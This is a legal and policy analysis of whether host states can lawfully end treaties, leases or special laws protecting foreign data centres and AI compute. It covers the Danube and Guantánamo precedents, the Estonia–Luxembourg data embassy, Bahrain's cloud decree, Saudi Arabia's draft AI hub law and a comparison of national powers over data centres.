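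An election in a host country almost certainly will not qualify if the end of communism did not. A host might have a better argument based on changes in AI, for instance if it had agreed to ordinary cloud services and later found the site running far more capable systems than it had been told about. But companies and governments have been predicting rapid progress in AI for years, so it would be hard to call the change unforeseen. And if the treaty had a review clause, judges would probably tell the host to use it.

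Hungary's last main argument was that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty first. The Court held that Hungary had acted too early, because building the workaround was lawful and the breach came only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary had also helped bring the breach about by abandoning its own works. The Court added that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it, so violations of other agreements do not count for this purpose. This rule would apply to an event like the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models. A host could call such an order a material breach if its treaty promised continued access to those models, but not if the treaty covered only land and electricity.

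The Court held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It also rejected the idea that a treaty lapses when both sides have broken it. Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, had to negotiate in good faith and compensate each other, unless they agreed otherwise.

The Court distinguished the law of treaties, which determines whether a treaty is still in force, from the law of state responsibility, which determines what a state owes for acting as if it were not. A host state with no right to withdraw from a treaty may still be able to shut down the site. If it does so, the treaty remains formally in force and the host owes reparation.

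International law also limits how the home state can respond. Czechoslovakia had diverted between 80 and 90 percent of the Danube's water, and Slovakia suggested that this could count as a lawful countermeasure, a breach excused because it responds to an earlier breach. The Court accepted that Hungary had acted wrongly first and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work, but found the diversion disproportionate. A home state whose company had been unlawfully expelled therefore could not suspend every obligation it owed the host. It would be freer to withhold benefits it had never promised, such as future export licences for chips.

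### Guantánamo Bay

Under the wording of the agreements it signed, Cuba has no lawful way to end the Guantanamo Bay lease alone. The 1903 lease is open-ended, and a 1934 treaty set out how it could end. Article III of that treaty, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Naval Station Guantanamo Bay* (2022), keeps the lease in force until both governments agree to change or cancel it, and preserves the base's boundaries so long as the United States does not abandon it. The U.S. Navy's history of the base gives the same two ways for the lease to end. According to Strauss, in *Cuba and State Responsibility for Human Rights at Guantanamo Bay*, Cuba regained a smaller site under the same lease, Bahia Honda, through abandonment. The United States never used that site and had abandoned it by 1916.

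Article 54 therefore doesn't help Cuba without American agreement. Article 56 is little more help, because it covers treaties with no provision on termination, and this treaty has one, although Cuba dislikes it. Cuba has to argue that the lease was invalid from the beginning or has since lost its force.

The argument that the Guantánamo lease was void from the beginning is based on coercion. American troops occupied Cuba after the Spanish-American War of 1898, and Congress would return control only if Cuba accepted the Platt Amendment, which required it to sell or lease land for naval stations. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Resumen's *Why is the US Military Base in Guantánamo Illegal?* relies on that article and on the principle that no country may keep a base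 on another's territory against its will.

The charge of coercion is hard to dispute historically, but the dates make it difficult to sustain legally. Under Article 4, the convention does not apply to treaties that states concluded before it was in force for them, and in 1903 international law had no general ban on obtaining a treaty by force. The United States can also point out that in 1934 the two countries repealed the Platt Amendment's terms but kept the lease. Cuba could answer that it was not bargaining freely in 1934 either, because American forces had intervened there in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. I expect a court would sympathize with that answer but still hold Cuba to the treaty.

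Other lawyers have looked for a flaw that developed later. De Zayas (2004), in *The Status of Guantánamo Bay and the Status of the Detainees*, lists several theories, including an implied right to denounce the lease and the doctrine of "unequal treaties", which the Soviet Union promoted and most Western states never accepted. In 1970 Cuba argued that the lease had lost its purpose. The original aim was to let the United States protect Cuba's independence, and the 1934 treaty had replaced that relationship with one of friendship between equals. Strauss notes that a number of international lawyers thought Cuba might have succeeded by arguing that circumstances had changed. But according to dwkcommentaries' *Does Cuba Have a Right To Terminate the U.S. Lease of Guantanamo*, his own book on the lease is pessimistic, because tribunals are reluctant to accept the plea and Cuba has waited so long.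 The Danube case seems to support the pessimistic view.

Material breach may be Cuba's best argument, because it does not require disputing how the lease was agreed in 1903. The lease allows "coaling or naval stations only, and for no other purpose", but the base has housed a prison for terrorism suspects since 2002. Opinio Juris' *Cuba, the Guantanamo Treaty, and the International Court of Justice* (2005) found the likely American defence weak. Strauss, however, points out that the US Navy itself defined the functions of a "naval station", and that friendly Cuban governments accepted wider uses for decades.

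Cuba has never tested any of this in court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Likewise, neither government in an AI compute hosting treaty with the United States could count on getting a ruling unless the treaty had a clause sending disputes to a court or tribunal.

Cuba's official position, stated by its foreign ministry in 2004, is that a lease gives a temporary right and that the land should return "by peaceful means". Strauss calls this ambiguous, because it treats the lease as valid and the American presence as illegal. Cuba has also tried practical pressure, cutting off the base's water in 1964, and the Americans responded by making the base self-sufficient in water and power. The operator of a gigawatt data centre would struggle to do the same. In September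 2026, Yeni Şafak's *Cuba vows never to be colony after Trump map post* (2026) described relations between the two countries as the most tense in decades. The base was still there that October, when it marked the US Navy's 251st anniversary (Fernandez, 2026, *U.S. Navy Celebrates 251st Anniversary While Guantánamo Base Highlights Its Historic Significance*).

### A hosting treaty with a notice clause

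If a treaty protecting a data centre lets either the host or the home state end it on two years' notice, the host can lawfully withdraw on those terms under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It needs no reason unless the treaty requires one. The 1966 agreement on Diego Garcia has a similar notice clause, and Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg also has an exit clause.

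The host must keep all its promises, including any promise of electricity or inviolability, until the two-year notice period ends. It probably also owes some help with the move. The closest authority is the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), an advisory opinion about the World Health Organization's regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt signed the Camp David agreement, some member states wanted to move the office to Jordan, and states disagreed about whether the two-year notice clause in the hosting agreement covered a move. The Court said that, whatever the clause meant, the organisation and Egypt had to consult in good faith, negotiate an orderly transfer and allow a reasonable period of notice.

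In that case the hosted party wanted to leave, but the Court described the duties as mutual. A state hosting a data centre would presumably have to allow time to move customers' work and not cut the power suddenly during the move.

A court with jurisdiction could order the host to respect the notice period, but not to keep the site open after it ends. Even an order to respect the notice period might come too late. Congo filed its case against Uganda in June 1999 and got judgment in December 2005. Interim orders are much faster. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), Congo asked for one on 19 June 2000 and the court granted it on 1 July, although Congo later complained that Uganda had not obeyed it.

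### A treaty with no exit clause

Whether withdrawal is lawful here depends on the kind of treaty. If it mainly protects a foreign site, the host can argue that the nature of hosting implies a right to end it. The Alexandria opinion partly supports this argument, because the Court looked to other hosting agreements and to Article 56 for guidance on notice. But nobody in that case disputed the organisation's right to choose its office locations, and a host's right to evict is less certain.

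If the two governments have invested together, their treaty is more like the one on the Danube. The Abu Dhabi campus partly fits this description, since Emirati money is at stake in both countries. Such a host would probably have no right to withdraw unilaterally unless the other side seriously breached the treaty.

A host with an implied right to leave the treaty must give at least twelve months' notice. Without that right, the treaty continues and a host that leaves owes reparation for the loss it causes. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice came fairly close to the equivalent of ordering a host to reopen a site. It held by thirteen votes to two that the parties must set up joint operation unless they agreed otherwise, but its final orders did not specifically require Hungary to build the dam it had abandoned. The Court also cannot enforce its own judgments. The winning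 state can go to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response, so the likely outcome is a long negotiation about money.

### A private lease with no treaty

The Vienna Convention does not cover ordinary commercial sites, and general international law does not oblige a host state to keep a foreign business on its territory forever. Whether a withdrawal is lawful depends first on the host's own law and the contract. A state landlord may be able to refuse to renew the lease or terminate it for breach. If the landlord is a private company, the government is not a party to the lease and has to act through permits, regulation or expropriation, each with its own legal conditions.

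What the host owes also depends on domestic law and the contract, though an investment treaty may give the company a separate claim for compensation. The company cannot sue in the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases. Its home government could bring a case there if the host had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but normally only after the company had sought a remedy in the host's courts. The government would also have to show that the host had breached international law, not just the lease.

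The host's own judges are therefore the ones most likely to keep the site open. In some countries they could suspend the cancellation of a permit or order a landlord to honour a lease. How far an operator can rely on them depends on whether they are independent of the government and whether the legislature can change the law they are applying. A contract may send disputes to judges or arbitrators abroad, but they would still need the host's authorities to reopen the site and restore power. Nebius would be in this position with its chips at Oxagon, unless an unpublished agreement gives it more protection.

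## On what terms can a data embassy be ended?

The best-known data embassy is Estonia's in Luxembourg. Either country can end the agreement behind it on 24 months' notice, without giving a reason. Under Bahrain's 2018 law, a foreign customer keeps its protection for only 120 days after the cabinet withdraws it, and a Saudi draft law sets the same period for one type of site.

Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* recounts that Estonia started looking for storage abroad after cyberattacks, including a wave in 2007 that knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. At first, its diplomats carried hard drives of critical state data to ordinary embassies, according to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). A modern data embassy can also keep services running. If systems at home fail, the network automatically sends traffic to the servers abroad, and citizens can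 still use the tax system and the official registries. A government that lost such a site at short notice could therefore lose services in use as well as a backup.

### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

The prime ministers of Luxembourg and Estonia signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text is in the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017). Under the agreement, Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, in working order, and Estonia rents it. The servers and software licences belong to Estonia.

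Article 3 makes the space inviolable. Luxembourg's police, soldiers, judges and civil servants may not enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative, and nobody may search the premises, requisition them or seize them to satisfy a debt. But the article presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that could endanger safety and needs immediate protective measures. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no such exception for embassies. An exception for fires makes sense in a building with other tenants. The exception for other emergencies is vaguer, and in practice Luxembourg's officials would decide on the spot what counted as one.

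Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the space from intrusion and damage, which means NATO standards of physical security, according to the government's explanatory note. Article 5 gives the equipment and licences immunity from "every form of legal process", so a company that won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have the servers seized. Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores there as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable.

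Article 6 also allows Estonia to encrypt its communications and forbids Luxembourg to censor or restrict them, so Luxembourg could not lawfully make the site unworkable by slowing its network connection. The article gives the site the same priority as a diplomatic mission in an outage. The agreement is less specific about electricity, but cutting the power would presumably violate the duty in Article 2 to provide the premises in "full working condition".

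Under Article 7, Estonia agreed not to use the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. The agreement sets no penalty for misuse and gives Luxembourg no right to inspect the premises. If Luxembourg suspected that somebody was launching cyberattacks from the room, it could negotiate, go to arbitration or give notice to end the agreement, but it could send in the police only in an emergency.

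Luxembourg's government said in its explanatory note that the Estonian data embassy is not an embassy in legal or diplomatic terms, that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and that the agreement gives no immunity to individuals. An Estonian technician who committed a crime in the server room could be prosecuted in Luxembourg like anyone else. Even so, data embassies are often described as if they were real embassies. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Allan that a true data embassy gives server racks the same immunity and inviolability as a physical embassy.

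Unlike a real embassy, Estonia's server room has only the protections in the 2017 agreement, so what happens after termination depends on how well the negotiators drafted its exit clause.

### How the Estonian agreement can end

Under Article 10, either side can give written notice at any time, and the agreement ends 24 months later. The agreement has no expiry date, so Luxembourg cannot leave by declining to renew it. To leave in less than 24 months, Luxembourg would need Estonia's consent or one of the exceptional grounds in general treaty law, such as a material breach.

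Disputes that the two governments cannot settle go to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one within two months, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither country. If any of these appointments has not been made after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it. A tribunal could therefore start work with most of the notice period left.

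Estonia probably could not use arbitration to stop Luxembourg from ending the agreement. Luxembourg needs no grounds to end it, so a tribunal would have little to review beyond whether the notice was proper. Arbitration would be more useful against misconduct by Luxembourg during the two-year notice period, such as blocking Estonian engineers or declaring a dubious emergency.

After termination, Luxembourg may hand the data, equipment and licences only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify that person, it must protect the property as it would its own archives and release it only to a legal representative of Estonia. The clause seems written for a crisis in which Estonia is occupied or two governments claim to represent it. Luxembourg could not keep the machines or give them to a creditor, but it would have to decide for itself which claimant was lawful.

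Article 10 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg sets no deadline for collecting the equipment and has no rule on who pays for the move. It also doesn't suspend the notice period during a war, so Luxembourg could lawfully give notice while an Estonian government in exile was running the country's registries from those servers. That is hard to imagine between two members of the EU and NATO, but a government copying the agreement with a less reliable host should probably add a clause to prevent it.

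### Monaco's version

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, for space in a data centre at Bissen. Monaco wanted a secure site at least 150 kilometres from its own territory, according to the *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) from Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés. Luxembourg again stated that the site is not an embassy and that no individual gets immunity. The agreement again presumes consent to entry in a fire or other emergency.

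Monaco did get more detailed promises about access. Only Monaco's officials, authorised agents and judicial authorities may enter, and Luxembourg may not obstruct them. A Monégasque judge could therefore inspect servers in Luxembourg that a Luxembourg judge could not. The ban on entry also covers officials of third countries.

Another clause normally requires Luxembourg to give Monaco six months' notice before it transfers the premises or changes their manager. Luxembourg owns the premises through its majority stake in a company called Luxconnect. The Estonian agreement has no equivalent clause. Without one, the building could pass to an owner the tenant would not have chosen without the host government breaking the treaty.

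### Bahrain's cloud law

Luxembourg negotiates with one state at a time, whereas Bahrain passed a general law that its government can apply to many foreign states and their companies. That law, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Bahrain Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018), places a foreign customer's content under the laws, courts and public authorities of the customer's home state, provided that Bahrain's Council of Ministers has put both that state and the data centre on an approved list.

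A court in the customer's home state can then order the cloud provider to disclose, preserve or give access to the content. The provider must send Bahrain's Attorney General a copy of the order. If the foreign court asks, Bahraini authorities must help enforce an order that is final and no longer open to appeal.

Bahrain's Council of Ministers can take a state or a data centre off the list by publishing a regulation. The decree does not require it to give grounds or advance warning. The old rules continue for 120 days after the regulation takes effect, about a sixth of the time Estonia would have. If a provider has several data centres in Bahrain, removing one removes them all, so a customer could not keep its protection by moving to another of them.

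Even after removal from the list, the servers can stay and the cloud contract can continue, but the content presumably comes under Bahrain's ordinary law again. A customer with sensitive data would have four months to move it out, while one not worried about Bahraini courts might stay.

Even while it applies, the decree gives weaker protection than the Luxembourg agreements. It settles which state has jurisdiction over the content but does not make the building inviolable or the hardware immune, and it has no procedure for a foreign government to challenge its removal. Bahrain could also repeal the whole law by itself. The decree preserves any additional protection in a treaty, so a cautious government would also want a treaty.

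### Saudi Arabia's draft law

The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), opened a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft is mostly about whose law applies to data, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that "AI" appears only in the title. A "hub" is a data centre or a physically separate part of one, and the draft describes three kinds.

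- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use. It needs a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, and it is the closest to Estonia's site. The draft offers immunities for staff as well as for premises, communications and data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, so on paper it goes further than Luxembourg did.
- An extended hub has a private operator, which hosts material for itself or its subscribers under the foreign state's law, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. It also needs a bilateral agreement, and the foreign government has to ensure that the operator follows the rules.
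- A virtual hub belongs to a Saudi-incorporated service provider. Each customer's content comes under the law of the customer's home state, if Saudi Arabia has approved that state. No bilateral agreement is necessary. This is close to the Bahraini model.

Saudi Arabia would keep some right to intervene. According to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), its officials could enter a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency. "National emergency" is a broad term, and a host that wanted access might use it to justify entry. For virtual hubs, the authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting some content might harm the kingdom or interfere in another state's internal affairs.

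Under the Saudi draft, the Council of Ministers or its delegate could terminate any hub agreement or cancel any approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state ended. This is stricter than the rule in Bahrain, where the cabinet needs no grounds at all, but probably not by much. Governments usually have wide discretion to decide what national security requires, and the draft also provides that nothing in it may prejudice Saudi safety, security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.

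Law firms describe the wind-down period differently. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) gives 120 days for virtual hubs and, for private and extended hubs, the period set in the bilateral agreement. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* also reports that the period depends on the type of hub. Pinsent Masons reported 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it, without separating the types. Al Tamimi's reading seems more likely because it is the most detailed and Reed Smith broadly supports it. On that reading, a foreign government could negotiate 24 months or more for a private hub, while customers of a virtual hub would have to accept the statutory 120 days.

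A bilateral agreement could also limit the cabinet's power to terminate. If the agreement were a treaty that allowed termination only on two years' notice, Saudi Arabia could not cite its own statute to justify leaving earlier. But if the treaty also included the statute's national-security ground, the notice period would offer much less protection.

As of early December 2026, Saudi Arabia does not seem to have enacted the draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not yet in force, and Internet Policy Review called it a draft in late August. The draft's terms may change, and no foreign government or company can rely on them yet.

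| | Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Bahrain's decree | Saudi draft: private and extended hubs | Saudi draft: virtual hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | Either state | Bahrain's Council of Ministers | Saudi Council of Ministers or its delegate | Saudi Council of Ministers or its delegate |
| Notice | 24 months, in writing | None before the regulation takes effect | No statutory minimum reported; an agreement could set one | No minimum reported |
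| Grounds | None needed | None needed | Safety, national security, sovereignty, or the end of diplomatic relations | The same |
| Wind-down | Protections last through the notice period; assets then go only to Estonia's representative | 120 days | Probably set by the bilateral agreement | 120 days, possibly longer |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration by three arbitrators | No procedure | Presumably set by the bilateral agreement | No special procedure reported |

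### Could a private AI laboratory use one?

The Luxembourg agreements protect a state's own property. The Estonian agreement gives immunity to equipment that the Republic of Estonia owns and makes the archives it stores inviolable. A private AI laboratory renting an adjacent room would get neither protection, even if it were Estonian.

One solution would be for the laboratory's government to own the servers and let the laboratory run them as a contractor. The government would then hold the immunity and could presumably waive it, as a state can waive its diplomats' immunity. The laboratory would have no say unless its contract gave it one. It would be safer from the host but more dependent on its own government, which an American developer might not want after the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

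Model weights could count as archives if a state stored them. Article 6 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg covers "all data and information systems" that Estonia keeps on the premises, whatever they contain, and a file of weights is data. It is less clear what the state may do with the weights. Running a model for government departments would fit the agreement's purpose fairly well, but selling access to millions of customers probably would not, and Luxembourg could object under Article 7.

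Two governments could write a new treaty that covered commercial AI and named a private company as the beneficiary, but the host would have good reasons to refuse. If a company's equipment were immune from every form of legal process, an unpaid local supplier could not seize it and a regulator could not get a court order to inspect it. Luxembourg accepted such immunity for one room of government records, while the Philippines refused it for New Clark City, a far larger site meant for businesses.

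Even the fire exception would be disputed for a large AI cluster. A host that believed a model was helping somebody build a weapon might call that an emergency endangering safety, and the Estonian agreement arguably allows this reading. Estonia's negotiators had little reason to worry about this because a population register is not dangerous. An AI laboratory would want a narrower definition of an emergency, while a sensible host would want a wider one, or at least a right to inspect.

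Bahrain's decree fits private AI better in that it expressly covers private foreign companies and defines customer content to include software, data and the results of computation. That definition seems to cover both model weights that a laboratory uploads and weights that it trains in Bahrain. But the decree protects the customers of companies that sell cloud services to the public, so a laboratory that built a data centre only for itself would apparently fall outside it. A laboratory that rented capacity would still have no protection for the hardware.

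A Saudi extended hub is probably the closest match for a private laboratory, since it would let an operator host its own systems under foreign law. It is uncertain how much immunity the hub would get. Al Tamimi & Company says the rules for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, but CMS found the draft unclear on whether private hubs' privileges carry over. O'Connell describes extended hubs as hosting data for the foreign state, which would suit a private laboratory less well. A laboratory should therefore insist that the bilateral agreement list its protections.

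The laboratory would also need its government to want that agreement and to answer for the laboratory's compliance. It could later lose the site over a diplomatic quarrel unrelated to its conduct. The two governments would have negotiated its wind-down period, and the laboratory might have had little influence on the terms.

The virtual hub would be easier to qualify for. Humain's unnamed American customer might qualify if Saudi Arabia enacted the law, approved Humain as a provider and approved the United States as a home state. American law would then govern the customer's content, and the customer would get 120 days' grace, but CMS lists no privileges for virtual hubs.

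That would be enough time to copy the model weights to another country, but not to replace the computing capacity. Even Estonia's 24 months, which is generous for a room of government servers, might be too short for a laboratory with a gigawatt site.

### Can a country be sovereign on somebody else's land?

Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that a state can control its systems without keeping them at home. Debates about digital sovereignty usually assume otherwise. The abstract of Rachovitsa's paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). On this view, Estonia keeps control by combining technology with a purpose-built treaty that gives the data centre diplomatic status.

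The argument for a data embassy is strongest for a small country with a dangerous neighbour. Estonia's records may well be safer in Luxembourg under a treaty than in Tallinn under Estonian law, because the main threat to them is a foreign attack, not Luxembourg changing its mind. In return for that protection, Estonia can reasonably accept a treaty that can be ended on two years' notice. A laboratory deciding whether to train models in the Gulf is in a different position, because it can usually build at home and going abroad adds a risk from the host state.

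"Diplomatic status" may be too strong a term, given what Luxembourg's government told its parliament. The label could matter when a third country is involved. A treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg does not bind Russia or the United States, so any duty they have to leave the site alone must come from general international law. Rachovitsa looks for such duties in diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, and identifies legal concerns about putting the model into practice.

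Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru is more sceptical, and asks in Internet Policy Review whether data embassies are "sovereignty washing", in which a country claims independence while still depending on foreign companies. Microsoft helped assess whether Estonia's plan was technically viable, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported Estonia's government cloud. Saudi Arabia's ambitions rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat calls Saudi Arabia and Bahrain "sovereignty-sellers" because they are offering to host other countries' data rather than seeking a safe place for their own.

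The objection is right that a treaty with the host cannot cover everything a data embassy depends on. Luxembourg can promise to keep its police out, but not that an American supplier will keep providing software updates or that the US government will let it. Article 5 protects Estonia's licences from legal process but does not oblige a vendor to renew them. It also matters who holds the encryption keys, and no agreement with the host settles that.

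The treaty is still useful because it deals with a separate risk, that the host will interfere. A government that stores its data at home on American software depends on suppliers in the same way. The degree of dependence also varies. Estonia owns its servers in Luxembourg, and those would be harder for a supplier to switch off than a cloud account.

The objection has more force against current commercial versions. G42 (2026) launched a Digital Embassies framework at Davos in January, with an operating system of security and access controls called Greenshield. Agreements between governments are supposed to settle jurisdiction first. G42's subsidiary Core42 then applies a customer's rules to that customer's data and AI systems wherever they run. G42's partnership with Microsoft supports the service.

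*AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), published by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, proposes a framework for trusted digital embassies. The framework has five dimensions and is meant to give governments a common reference in place of one-off bilateral experiments, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). It is voluntary, so a host state could ignore it without breaking any law. Allan reports Gartner's prediction that at least 15 percent of nations in unstable regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029.

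A government that used G42's service in Abu Dhabi would depend on the UAE to keep its promises as host, on G42 to run the machines, and on the United States to keep allowing the chips and Microsoft's software to be used there. A treaty could require the UAE to give two years' notice and perhaps make it answerable for G42's conduct, but the United States could still change its export rules during those two years.

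## What powers do governments have over data centres, and how do they differ between countries?

Most foreign data centres have neither a treaty nor a special hub law to protect them, so the host's ordinary law applies. The table lists the main laws behind five powers a host may have over such a site. It leaves out a good deal, including most regional rules.

| | Compel access to data | Enter or seize equipment | Restrict ownership or land use | Take control in an emergency | Cut or ration power |
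|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes: Criminal Procedure Law (2022) | Yes, on a prosecutor's order: same law | Commercial Companies Law (2021) limits foreigners only in strategic sectors; emirates control land | Constitution, Article 21: taking for public benefit, with compensation | Yes: each emirate's energy authority |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes: Criminal Procedure Law (2013) | Yes: same law | Investment Law (in force 2025) allows for closed sectors; separate law on foreign-owned land | Basic Law, Article 18: taking in the public interest, with fair compensation | Yes: Electricity Law (2020) |
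| India | Yes: Information Technology Act (2000), section 69 | Yes: Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (2023), the criminal procedure code | Approval for many investors from bordering countries: foreign-exchange rules (2019) | For rescue work: Disaster Management Act (2005). For telecoms networks: Telecommunications Act (2023) | Yes: Electricity Act (2003) |
| Malaysia | Yes: Criminal Procedure Code | Yes: same code | Foreign buyers of land generally need state approval: National Land Code | For licensed networks: Communications and Multimedia Act (1998) | Yes: Electricity Supply Act (1990) |
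| Singapore | Yes: Criminal Procedure Code (2010) | Yes: same code | Significant Investments Review Act (2024); leases of State land | Requisition of Resources Act (1985) | Yes: Electricity Act (2001) |
| Ireland | Yes, for some offences: Criminal Justice Act (2011) | Yes, with a warrant: Offences Relating to Information Systems Act (2017) | Screening of Third Country Transactions Act (2023); planning law | Compulsory purchase of land; more would probably need new legislation | Yes: Electricity Regulation Act (1999) and the Grid Code |
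| United Kingdom | Yes: Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Yes, usually with a warrant: Police and Criminal Evidence Act (1984) | National Security and Investment Act (2021); planning law | Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Yes: Energy Act (1976) and the Grid Code |
| China | Yes: Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Yes: Criminal Procedure Law | Foreign Investment Law (2019); telecoms licences; no private ownership of land | National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Yes: load-management rules (2023) |
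| United States | Yes: Stored Communications Act (1986), amended by the CLOUD Act (2018) | Yes, normally with a warrant: Fourth Amendment | Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (2018); some states restrict land sales | Limited: Defense Production Act (1950), International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Yes: Federal Power Act, section 202(c), and state rules |

All nine governments can demand data and search premises, and all have some control over land and electricity. They differ more in who has to approve an order and whether the operator can get an independent court to stop it.

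### Getting at the data and the machines

In the United States, investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get the contents of a customer's files. In Britain, a minister issues the most intrusive warrants, but a judicial commissioner must also approve them. India's Information Technology Act lets a senior official order a company to decrypt data, and a committee of other officials reviews the order. China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security services need data, after an approval process inside the government. A foreign operator that receives an unreasonable order therefore has a better chance of resisting it in Britain or the United States than in China.

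A disclosure order is usually more useful to a government than a search, because a seized server provides little evidence if its disks are encrypted and the keys are abroad. But a search may harm the operator more, because police who seize a rack of shared machines can interrupt service for customers unconnected to the investigation.

Governments also use data localisation rules to keep data within their reach. These rules require companies to keep certain data in the country or bar them from sending it to particular places, and more than 100 countries now have them, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, lists China, the UAE and India among the countries that have adopted or tightened such rules, partly to stop foreign governments from accessing the data. An operator that leaves one of these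 countries may lose local customers whose data has to stay there.

Many governments also classify data centres as critical infrastructure. The EU and Britain do, and Singapore has a similar category. Operators then have security and incident-reporting duties, and in Britain they also get priority help from the security agencies. A&O Shearman describes a much stricter European Commission proposal from January 2026. It would ban data centre operators from using components from designated high-risk suppliers in their key systems, and could make them phase out equipment they already have, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. If a host state designated the maker of a site's main hardware under such a rule, the operator would have to rebuild the site or close it.

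### Stopping a project without ending an agreement

A large data centre needs zoning consent, environmental permits, water, a grid connection and often a tax concession. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors in *AI Data Center Buildout* that delay or withdrawal of any one of these can be enough to damage a project. National, regional and municipal bodies share the decisions, so a president who welcomes a foreign operator may not be able to secure a town council's approval. International law can nevertheless hold the state responsible for the actions of both.

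Richardson and colleagues studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations, difficulty finding customers or other major barriers for 12 percent of them. The causes reported most often were politics and regulation in the host country, or shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the usual obstacle. The national figures are uncertain, since some may cover little more than ten projects and all depend on local press coverage.

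Governments can also use ownership rules to undo a deal after it has closed. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review a purchase and order the buyer to sell. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, which it had bought the year before.

Singapore could stop new data centres without such a law because the state owns most of the land. Over five years, the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial State land with a combined IT capacity of 768 megawatts, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years. In response, it stopped releasing State land for data centres and paused their development on existing State land, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The ministry had told the industry about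 the pause in 2019, but more than a year later a member of parliament was still asking whether there was a moratorium, which suggests that a state that owns the land can impose one with little publicity.

The pause restricted new data centres but left running ones alone. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reported that companies finished some existing projects and expansions while it lasted. In January 2022 the government said it had completed its review and would be "more selective" about new data centres. It also planned to make existing ones more efficient over time, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). A pilot scheme for new applications followed.

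Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021. By February 2026 it had more than 1,400, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026). A company already running data centres there in 2019 mostly lost the chance to expand, and it probably gained from the shortage of new competitors. Its longer-term risk is that the government can decline to renew a lease of State land when it expires.

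### Ireland's grid connections

Ireland regulated data centres through the electricity grid rather than through land use. Data centres used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). On 23 November 2021, the CRU directed the grid operators to apply new criteria when assessing new data centres. The operators had to consider whether the site was in a part of the grid short of capacity, whether it could bring its own generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could cut its consumption on request.

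The direction "did not constitute a moratorium", according to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament. But the grid operators could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the system, and EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission grid, had found the Greater Dublin area to be constrained. Developers could still apply for a connection there but had little reason to expect one. The law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a "de facto" moratorium.

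The CRU, which made this decision, is an independent regulator accountable to a parliamentary committee and not to the minister. An Irish government that had promised a foreign company a connection therefore probably could not have ordered the CRU to provide it. An operator negotiating with a government may want to know which of the things it needs that government has the power to grant.

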